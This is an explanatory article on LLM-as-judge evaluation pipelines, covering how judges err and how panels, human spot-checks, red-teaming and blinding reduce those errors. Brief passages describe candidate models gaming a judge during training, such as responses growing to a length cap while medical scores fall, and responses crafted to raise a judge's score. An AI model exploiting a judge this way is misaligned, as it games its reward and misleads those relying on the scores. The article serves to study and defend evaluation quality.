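# Defences for LLM-as-judge pipelines: several judges, human spot-checks, red-teaming and blinding to consequences

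## What is a model judge, and how does it go wrong?

A model judge is a large language model that scores, labels or compares the output of another model. Developers use judges for questions that no simple program can answer, such as whether a medical reply leaves out a warning or whether a chatbot misled its user. People can grade such output too, but they are slow and expensive, and one evaluation may involve many thousands of responses. Judges now produce scores for public benchmarks and safety tests, and rewards for some kinds of model training.

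Model judges also make mistakes, and many follow a pattern. Researchers have proposed four defences. A pipeline can combine the verdicts of several judges (a panel), compare a sample of verdicts with a person's (spot-checks), search for inputs that the judge gets wrong (red-teaming), or hide from the judge whatever should not affect its verdict (blinding). Each works against only some kinds of error.

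Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the method and gave it its first systematic test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and asked GPT-4 to compare chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with human voters on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as the voters agreed with each other. This result did much to establish the practice, and the paper documented several biases that researchers still study. The models used as judges in 2023 are obsolete, but researchers still use the paper's vocabulary and benchmark.

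### From a response to a decision

A judging pipeline starts with an item, which is one question or task. The model under test, called the candidate, produces a response. A rubric sets out what counts as a good response, either in a single line or as a weighted list of criteria. Software puts the item, the response and the rubric into a judge prompt, and the judge returns a verdict. *LLM judges on trial*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists three common forms of verdict: pass or fail, a rating on a scale, and a count of mistakes. The pipeline then averages the verdicts over all items into an aggregate score, which someone uses to make a decision.

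That action may be a ranking or a safety decision. Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark with 500 prompts, ranks models by having a judge compare each candidate's answers with those of one fixed reference model. For safety, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used a toolbox called Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, a researcher writes a short instruction about a behaviour to look for, and an auditor model plans a scenario and converses with the candidate. A judge then scores the transcript on several safety-relevant dimensions, and people review the most worrying transcripts.

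When a judge is used in training, its verdicts directly change the model being judged. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) had a small model write eight responses to each prompt. A judge scored every response against a rubric, and the training algorithm made the higher-scoring ones more likely. In this setup, nobody reads the aggregate score before it takes effect.

A model judge works either pointwise, scoring one response on its own, or pairwise, picking the better of two responses to the same item or declaring a tie where the prompt allows one. Zheng and colleagues noted early on that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, while pointwise scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the term "pairwise–pointwise gap" for cases where the pairwise verdicts look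 decisive although the average pointwise scores are almost equal.

The shift between judges affects which scores can be compared. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical language models, used the open model Gemma-4-31B to grade answers on HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose original judge was GPT-4.1. It compares models only under the same judge and avoids comparing their scores with published HealthBench numbers.

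### Counting a judge's errors

Suppose a person and a judge both label the same 1,000 responses as correct or incorrect, and "correct" counts as positive. The numbers here are invented.

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: correct** | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| **Person: incorrect** | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| **Total** | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the judge marks positive, here 360 out of 400, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that it marks negative, here 420 out of 600, or 0.70. The candidate's true accuracy is 40%, but the accuracy calculated from the judge's marks is 54%, because the 180 wrong answers it marks positive outnumber the 40 right answers it marks negative.

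Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation:

expected score = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true accuracy + (1 − specificity)

With the rates above, a candidate whose true accuracy is 90% would score only 84%. This judge overrates candidates whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it. It also shrinks the gap between any two candidates to 60% of its true size. Their order stays the same if the judge has the same error rates for both, but can reverse if it is more lenient with one of them.

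The simplest summary of a judge is the share of items on which it agrees with the person, here 78%. Part of that agreement would arise by chance. The judge says "correct" 54% of the time and the person 40% of the time, so two unrelated labellers with those habits would agree on 0.54 × 0.40 + 0.46 × 0.60 = 49.2% of items. Cohen's kappa removes this part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

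Kappa is (0.78 − 0.492) / 0.508, or about 0.57, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when positives are rare, as they often are in safety tests. If 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain deception and the judge clears all 1,000, agreement is 98%, but kappa is zero, and so is sensitivity, the share of deceptive transcripts that the judge flags.

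Raw agreement has misled people on real data too. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 13 judges on trivia answers, a task on which people hardly disagree. Some judges that matched the human label more than 90% of the time still gave candidates scores more than 10 points off. (They prefer Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, because of theoretical objections to kappa itself.)

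Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. The best judge had raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Correcting for chance agreement, which the paper puts at about one third, would lower 0.849 only to about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie and the kappa figure seems to include them.

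All these measures treat the human label as the truth, an assumption that Lee and colleagues state. It is reasonable for trivia, but less so where experts disagree. On HealthBench's physician-labelled test set, *MeditronFO* reports that its judge matched individual physicians slightly better than the physicians matched one another (0.698 against 0.672, where 1 is a perfect match).

### Four kinds of error

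Two judges with identical error counts may need quite different repairs, so it helps to sort errors by what would reduce them.

Random noise is the mildest kind of error. The same judge can return different verdicts on the same prompt, even at temperature zero, which should remove randomness from its output. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this kind of error, and so does adding items. For the study's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the flips largely cancelled out, and the sets of top-ranked candidates were the same in all ten runs. For the noisier judges, two versions of Claude Sonnet, the top three or top five differed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

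Systematic bias does not average out. If a judge consistently favours the response in the first slot, testing it on more items only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was almost perfectly repeatable (0.992 out of 1) but had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. Someone who tested only for repeatability would have picked it. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others, is also a systematic bias. To reduce bias, a pipeline needs something from outside the judge: human labels, another judge with a different bias, or a design that makes the bias cancel.

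Some of a judge's failures appear only on unusual or manipulated input, such as garbled text or a response crafted to raise the score. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) discusses both problems. Such inputs are rare in a normal test set, so they barely affect average accuracy. A random sample of verdicts will probably miss them too, so finding them takes a deliberate search. Training the candidate on the judge's scores makes the problem worse, because it rewards responses the judge overrates and so makes them more common.

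The last kind is influence from context outside the response. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides a judge's input into an instruction, a question and one or more responses, changes one part in a way that should not affect which response is correct, and checks whether the verdict changes. For several of its twelve biases, the text of the response stays the same, but the judge also sees a remark that most people prefer one answer, a well-known model's name next to an answer, or a notice that an answer is a refined version. Consequence framing, which is text that tells the judge what its verdict will cause, may be another influence of this kind. The remedy is to remove the information if the judge can do its work without it.

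Lack of ability fits this scheme awkwardly. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) separates it from bias because a judge that cannot follow a proof has no preference for anything irrelevant. In a pipeline, it is like bias because re-running the judge rarely helps, and like the failures on unusual input because the errors cluster on certain items. A judge can also make such errors on problems it is able to solve. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, misled by the answers it was shown, accepted wrong ones in 14 of 20 trials on mathematics questions, including some it could solve when asked directly.

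### Position and length

Position bias is the easiest bias to detect, because the test needs no human labels. The judge compares two responses, then compares them again in the opposite order. If it picks the same slot both times, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. In 2023, on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time and Claude-v1 24%, and both favoured the first slot.

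Recent measurements of position bias differ widely, and much of the difference comes from how the judges were tested. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured a bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, on a scale from −1 to 1, and called it negligible. It showed judges two identical responses and allowed a tie, which is the obvious answer. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) forced a choice between two different but closely matched summaries. It found that swapping their order flipped between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The papers also measured different quantities, since Soumik's score is a net lean towards one slot, which can be zero even when many verdicts flip. For example, a judge that sticks to the first slot on 20% of pairs and to the second slot on another 20%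 has no net lean, but it flips on 40% of pairs.

A model's position bias can also change with the task and the prompt layout. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a small bias on MT-Bench (0.041, where the 21 judges ranged from 0.002 to 0.192). On news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the same model strongly favoured the second slot, with by far the largest bias of three judges. Zarei and colleagues reversed the bias in three of their four judges by moving the source article from after the summaries to before them; the favoured slot was usually the one next to the article. Stronger judges flip less often, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) still puts the flip rate at 12% to 15% for the MiniMax releases, compared with 32% for a much weaker, very small Qwen model.

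Length is harder to isolate, because a longer response may really be better. In the summaries study the longer of two summaries won 74% of decided comparisons. Once the researchers held all summaries to the same length budget, the longer one won 57%. Soumik took a more direct route and padded answers without adding new facts. The score here is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter, and it ran from −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred brevity, to +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B. (Formatting mattered more than either position or length: four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content.)

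Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any judge, including Llama 3.3 70B. They used natural answers under a single rubric and warn against generalising. The padded pairs are better evidence on whether length affects verdicts because they hold the content roughly constant, but there were only 50 of them and one model wrote all the padding.

Even a modest preference in a judge can have a large effect once a candidate trains against it. Before training, 4% of responses from the model that Liu and colleagues used reached a 4,000-character cap. After training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% did, and the model scored lower on medical questions than it had before training. Some of that fall must come from the cap, which cut the long answers short. In five other setups, the share of responses reaching the cap ranged from 0.2% to 76%. All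 five used a different judge and two also changed the training method, so these choices matter a good deal.

### What each defence takes for granted

The defences don't match the errors exactly. Spot-checks also catch some noise, for instance, and a panel can dilute a bias that only one member has. Each defence also relies on an assumption that may fail without showing in the scores. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reduces the assumption behind a panel of judges to the question "how independent are their errors?"

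| Defence | Main target | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of several judges | Random noise, and biases that differ from judge to judge | The judges tend to err on different items |
| Human spot-checks | Systematic bias in the aggregate score | The human labels are right, and the sampled items represent the rest |
| Red-teaming the judge | Failure on unusual or manipulated input | The search reaches the kinds of input that the pipeline will meet, and someone can fix what it finds |
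| Blinding | Influence from context outside the response | The pipeline can identify the irrelevant information and remove it without removing what the judge needs |

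## Why should several judges be better than one?

The case for using several judges rests on a theorem about majority voting from 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. It concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem's two conditions in modern terms. Every voter must have the same probability of picking the correct option, and that probability must be above one half. The votes must also be independent, so learning that one voter is right must not change the probability that another is. If both conditions hold, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the correct decision than a smaller one, and the probability that it does so approaches certainty as the group grows.

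Take three independent judges, each right on 70% of items. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is right in both cases, so the panel reaches 78.4%. Five such judges reach 83.7% and nine reach 90.1%. For n judges with accuracy p, the general formula is

panel accuracy = sum over all k > n/2 of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

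where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. The same arithmetic works against judges that do worse than chance. Three judges with 40% accuracy make a panel with 35.2%.

### Where the argument breaks down

If the three judges all err on exactly the same items, the panel's accuracy stays at 70%, and so would that of a panel of nine. Hiding the judges' verdicts from one another does not prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who never interact still err together when common causes affect them, such as misleading evidence or shared concepts and methods. The judges on a panel read the same response under the same rubric, and many were trained on overlapping text.

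Judges can also share a bias that their average accuracy doesn't reveal. Suppose 20% of items are polished but wrong answers that appeal to every judge. Each judge is right on 30% of these and on 80% of the ordinary items, so its overall accuracy is 70%. Within each group, the judges err independently.

| Panel size | Accuracy on ordinary items | Accuracy on polished wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
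|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge | 80.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 judges | 89.6% | 21.6% | 76.0% |
| 9 judges | 98.0% | 9.9% | 80.4% |

Overall accuracy improves, but the panel gets worse on the polished answers, where it most needed help, because most judges make the same mistake there and outvote the rest. With many more judges, overall accuracy would settle at 80%, the share of ordinary items. Agreement also becomes misleading, because three judges are unanimously wrong on 34% of the polished answers and unanimously right on only 3%.

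Condorcet's theorem also needs voters of equal ability. When abilities differ, a majority vote can be more accurate than the average judge but less accurate than the best one. For example, if one independent judge with 90% accuracy joins two with 60%, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. The two weaker judges outvote the best judge far more often when the best judge is right than when it is wrong.

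### The first widely used panel

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, 2024) gave the practice its usual form, a panel of small, cheap models from different families, which it called PoLL. Earlier work had combined several large judges for pairwise comparisons. PoLL's members were Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and each judged alone. On five sets of questions, each judge compared an answer with a reference answer and marked it correct or incorrect. The panel combined these marks by what the paper calls "max voting", which appears to mean a majority vote. On Arena-Hard, where the judges gave graded preferences, the panel took the mean.

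The paper mainly compared the panel with GPT-4, which was the usual judge at the time. It also lists scores for each panel member, so the panel can be compared with its own members, which is a harder test. The table shows kappa with human labels, and the averages are simple means of the three members' scores.

| Question set | GPT-4 | Average member | Best member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
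| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, single-hop | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |
| HotpotQA, multi-hop | not listed | 0.854 | 0.886 (Command R) | 0.871 |
| Bamboogle | not listed | 0.876 | 0.898 (Haiku) | 0.896 |

The panel scored higher than its average member on all five sets, by about 0.02 to 0.03. It scored lower than its best member on three of them, though never by much. The best member changed from set to set, and someone without human labels could not have known which to pick. Averaged over the five sets, the panel scored 0.861, and Haiku, the best single judge to use throughout, scored 0.853. This supports using a panel, but less strongly than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests.

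On Arena-Hard, the panel beat all its members. Its ranking of the candidates had a Kendall correlation of 0.778 with the human ranking, compared with 0.730 for the best member and 0.667 for GPT-4. Nine candidates make only 36 pairs, and these correlations mean that the panel matched the human ranking on 32 of them and GPT-4 on 30.

The result also depended on the prompt. GPT-4 did badly on Natural Questions partly because it used outside knowledge instead of matching the answer to the reference. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. The same instruction lowered GPT-3.5's kappa to 0.509 and the panel's to 0.699, below GPT-4's. When each used its better prompt, the panel still led, by 0.763 to 0.725. The panel also cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 at the prices of the time, which may have mattered more to many users than the difference in accuracy.

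### Rules for combining verdicts

A majority vote, the baseline in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), gives every judge the same weight. That is reasonable if the judges are about equally good and a wrong approval is about as harmful as a wrong rejection.

The mean suits graded scores. If the judges' errors are independent and scatter evenly around the true score, averaging N equally noisy judges divides the variance of the error by N. But a judge that uses the whole scale influences the mean more than one that gives almost everything a 4, regardless of which is more accurate, and one absurd score can distort the result. The median avoids this second problem because it doesn't depend on how far an outlying score lies from the rest, but it loses detail. For example, scores of 3, 4, 4 and scores of 4, 4, 5 have the same median.

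When judges agree closely, it makes little difference whether their scores are combined by mean or median. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 to score diagnoses, and took the mean because the median offered no clear advantage. The panel was consistently stricter than human experts, and neither method would correct that.

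Accuracy-weighted voting gives more accurate judges more weight. If the judges are independent and equally accurate on correct and incorrect items, and both kinds of item are equally common, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)). The judge with 90% accuracy from the earlier example gets a weight of 2.20, and the two with 60% get 0.41 each. The two weaker judges can no longer outvote the strong one, so the panel's accuracy returns to 90%, the same as the strong judge's alone. In simulations with six independent judges, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found meaningful gains over a plain majority when the judges differed in quality.

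The weights have to come from somewhere. Human labels are the obvious source. Dawid–Skene estimation, which two statisticians published in 1979 for human observers, tries to do without them. For verdicts of "correct" (the positive class here) or "incorrect", it works like this:

1. Give every item a provisional probability of being correct, such as the share of judges that marked it correct.
2. Treat these probabilities as the truth. Calculate what share of all items is correct, and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
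3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, then give each item its more probable label.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the current estimates are that 40% of items are correct, that judge A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and that judges B and C have 0.6 for both. A marks an item correct, but B and C mark it incorrect. The weight for "correct" is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0576, and the weight for "incorrect" is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0216. The probability that the item is correct is 0.0576 / (0.0576 + 0.0216), or about 73%, even though the majority marked it incorrect.

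*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that the method assumes judges' verdicts are independent once the true label is fixed. Because the true labels are unknown, the method infers accuracy from agreement. If several judges share a mistake, it treats their agreement as a sign of quality and gives them more weight.

It also needs a lot of data, because on a five-point scale it estimates 20 separate rates for each judge. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tested the effect of this by drawing 100 random panels of five from ten models and comparing their combined scores with human ratings. Ahn's own method, AGORA, also estimates how reliable each judge is, but it treats the scale as ordered and so estimates far fewer numbers. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest score. Each cell gives the rank correlation with human ratings, first on 50 items and then on the full set.

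| Rule | News summaries | Dialogue | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Median | 0.524 / 0.548 | 0.683 / 0.669 | 0.430 / 0.427 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.536 / 0.558 | 0.718 / 0.705 | 0.439 / 0.438 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

With 50 items, Dawid–Skene did worse than the plain mean on all three tasks. With the full sets of 360 to 19,725 items, it did better. The trimmed mean needs no estimation and was at least close to the mean everywhere. AGORA came first in every column, but it led the mean by at most 0.027. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias all the judges share.

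Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that the best rule for combining judges also varies with the task and the judges. Their method, which sets the judges' weights separately for each example, beat the strongest single judge in 12 of 16 test settings, by 0.039 in rank correlation on average. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), however, the best single judge beat every combination rule on three of four datasets.

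### When a judge fails outright

Sometimes a judge is completely wrong rather than slightly off. It may return malformed output that the software records as zero, or give everything top marks. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) studied how such failures affect a panel. The 13 open-weight judges they ran produced unreadable output for 0.6% of verdicts on one benchmark and 3.4% on another. The smallest judge failed on 33% of items in the second.

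In their model, each judge usually gives an unbiased score but sometimes gives an arbitrary one. The average error of the panel's mean is then

bias = average over the judges of [failure rate × (average failed score − true score)]

If the true score is 4 and each judge returns a zero 10% of the time, the mean is 0.4 too low on average, however many judges there are. The paper calls the bias unbounded, but that is true only if failed scores can be arbitrarily large. On a fixed scale, a range check limits the bias.

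RoPoLL keeps the panel but replaces the mean with the geometric median. When judges score several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, each judge's scores form a point, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. Taking an ordinary median for each attribute can miss a judge whose individual scores look plausible but whose combination is odd. The geometric median withstands arbitrary failures as long as fewer than half the judges fail on an item, so a panel of three can tolerate one failing judge.

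The team tested this by replacing scores at random in three-judge panels. In one test, they set each attribute score in 30% of the verdicts to either 0 or 4, the ends of the scale. The typical error (root mean square) was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. When failed verdicts were all zeros or mirror images of the true scores, the errors of the two methods differed by no more than about 0.3.

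With 40% of verdicts replaced by scores far outside the five-point scale, the mean had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median about 9.2. Even the smaller error makes the score useless. At that failure rate, at least two of the three judges fail on 35% of items, and no rule can then identify the sound one from the scores alone.

Without added failures, the geometric median raised the error by at most 6.4%, and usually by about 1%. That is a small increase in exchange for protection against failed judges, but the tests probably overstate the protection. They made judges fail at random, whereas a very long or foreign-language response may cause several to fail at once. A pipeline can also detect unreadable output and run the judge again, which fixes the most common natural failure before the scores are averaged.

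### Judges that approve almost everything

Unreadable verdicts also explain much of a result that counts against majority voting. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid, and human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges correctly identified more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

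These judges are better than chance overall but much worse than chance on invalid feedback, so majority voting makes them worse at rejecting it. If three independent judges each rejected 25% of invalid feedback, their majority vote would reject only 16%. The actual majority vote of the 14 judges rejected 19.2%.

Jain and colleagues proposed a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges do. They measured each rule by its largest error, over the six labelled models, in estimating the share of valid feedback. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points, the majority by 14.8 and the veto by 2.8. The project page, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, compares the last two figures. But 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable, and the majority rule rejected any item without eight approvals, so a missing verdict counted as a rejection. Once the researchers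 had repaired most of these, the majority's error fell to 4.8 points, which is the fair figure to compare with the veto's 2.8.

The logic of weighted voting still supports the veto. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% is 0.96 / 0.75 = 1.28 times as likely to approve valid feedback as invalid feedback, so its approval carries almost no information. It is 0.25 / 0.04 = 6.25 times as likely to reject invalid feedback as valid feedback. On the log scale that Bayes' rule uses, one rejection outweighs seven approvals. If 14 such judges were independent and 7.5% of items were invalid, the best rule would be to reject an item when at least three judges rejected it, close to the four that worked best in the study.

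The small error of the veto needs careful reading, however. It rejected only 30.9% of invalid feedback, and it also rejected 4.5% of valid feedback. Because invalid feedback was rare, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out in the total. Suppose a new candidate gave invalid feedback 30% of the time and the veto kept the same error rates. It would pass about 88% of that candidate's feedback, when only 70% was valid. Choosing the threshold also takes human labels, and the researchers appear to have chosen and tested it on the same six models. (Using such labels to correct the judges' scores directly reduced the largest error further, to 1.2 points.)

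A stricter veto catches more bad output but also rejects more good output. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines the extreme version for database code, where the panel accepts a query only if every judge does. With 14 independent judges that each approve 96% of valid items, requiring unanimity would let through only 56% of those items. In Singapore, even requiring unanimity would have let through 26% of the invalid feedback, because all 14 judges missed the same 26%.

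## How many independent votes does a panel of judges contain?

Condorcet's theorem assumes independent votes, but judges on a panel often make the same mistakes. To measure this overlap, researchers can mark each judge right or wrong on a set of human-labelled items, calculate how strongly the errors correlate, and convert the result into an effective number of votes. This is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the actual panel. One panel of nine well-known models had about two effective votes.

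### From error correlation to votes

Take two judges that are each wrong on 30% of items. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of items. Suppose both are in fact wrong on 17.2%. Their error correlation φ, the phi coefficient, divides this excess by the largest excess possible, which occurs when both judges err on exactly the same 30%:

φ = (0.172 − 0.09) / (0.30 − 0.09) = 0.39

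Now consider a panel of k judges, each with error rate ε, and the share of them that is wrong on a given item. If an error counts as 1 and a correct verdict as 0, one judge's record has variance ε(1 − ε). For n independent judges, the share that is wrong has variance ε(1 − ε) / n, so it becomes steadier as the panel grows. When the judges' errors have a mean pairwise correlation of φ, each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of φε(1 − ε), and the variance is

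[k × ε(1 − ε) + k(k − 1) × φε(1 − ε)] / k² = ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

*SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, uses this expression to explain why its panels gained so little. Setting it equal to ε(1 − ε) / n and solving for n gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The survey statistician Leslie Kish published the same correction in 1965 for samples in which people from the same group give similar answers. Clemen and Winkler (*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, 1985) made the general point that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

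With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges helps less and less, because the result cannot exceed 1/φ, here 2.56. A hundred judges with the same correlation would give 2.52 votes.

| Error correlation φ | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
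| 0.2 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 5.00 |
| 0.391 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

In the earlier example of polished wrong answers, each judge is 80% accurate on ordinary items and 30% accurate on polished ones. That gap alone produces a φ of 0.19, so nine such judges are equivalent to 3.6 independent votes.

Accuracy has a ceiling too. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, modelled each error as the result of a hidden score, part of which all the models share and part of which is private. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold. If the hidden scores have correlation ρ and each model has error rate ε, an unlimited number of models still leaves an error rate of

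Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds even for the best possible combination rule. For twelve models checking answers to medical exam questions, the average ρ was 0.55. Judges with that correlation and a 30% error rate would still be wrong on 24% of items, however many joined the panel. (ρ describes the hidden scores and is usually higher than φ for the same models.)

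### Nine judges from seven families

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured φ for nine judges on four tests of 1,000 items each. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the tests used language inference. On MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. In these three tests, 100 people labelled each item, and the most common label counted as the truth. On the fourth test, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses, and each item has a fixed correct answer.

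To estimate how a panel would perform if its judges voted independently, Kohli measured how often each judge confuses one label with another, separately for items on which people disagreed little, moderately or a lot. Kohli then simulated 10,000 rounds of voting per item, drawing each judge's vote independently from those rates and taking the majority.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
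| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy if votes were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Shortfall (points) | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The number of effective votes is a poor guide to how much accuracy a panel loses. It hardly changes across the tests, although the shortfall in accuracy ranges from 7 to 22 points. RewardBench has the fewest effective votes, but its shortfall is the smallest because the judges are already so accurate on it that they have little room to improve.

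Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli sorted the items into ten levels of difficulty instead of three. But difficulty here means how much people disagreed about an item, so an item that is clear to people but confusing to language models counts as easy, and its effect stays in the unexplained part.

The correlation matters most when the judges all agree. On MNLI, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent votes would have given an error rate of about 0.02%. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong labels. The judges also tended to err towards "contradiction", which was the right label for 16.5% of items but the panel's choice in about half of the cases where every judge was wrong.

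Changing the prompt did little to make the errors more independent. Rewording it, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the panel with 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ to 0.456, reduced the effective votes to 1.94 and lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning that amplifies shared errors. Alternatively, explicit reasoning may push models towards a stricter logical reading than the human labellers used. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

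Larger panels were not always better. Five judges supplied an average of 1.96 independent votes, 90% of what all nine supplied. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Kohli recommends caution when the number of effective votes is less than half the number of judges. This rule mainly measures how many effective votes a panel gets per judge. A nine-judge panel fails it whenever φ exceeds 0.125, even if that panel is more accurate than a two-judge panel, which always passes.

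### When the reference label is in doubt

Three of these tests treat the majority human answer as correct, and their items were chosen so that a third of them divide people strongly. For example, suppose people are asked whether "a man plays guitar on a stage" implies that he is performing for an audience. If 55 say yes and 45 say no, a judge that says no is marked wrong, and so is every other judge that reads the sentence the same way.

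Unreliable reference labels can make the errors of independent judges look correlated. Suppose that judges choose between two labels, are right 90% of the time and err independently, but that 10% of the reference labels are wrong. On the mislabelled items, the judges who answer correctly, on average 90% of them, are marked wrong. Each judge's apparent error rate is then 18%, and the correlation between two judges' apparent errors is φ = 0.0576 / 0.1476 = 0.39. Nine of these judges would appear to be worth 2.18 votes, the same figure as for MNLI.

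Human disagreement over the labels probably explains some of the MNLI result. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third with the most human disagreement, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's wrong answer. But disagreement can't explain the whole result. The panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench, which doesn't rely on a human vote, had the highest correlation of all.

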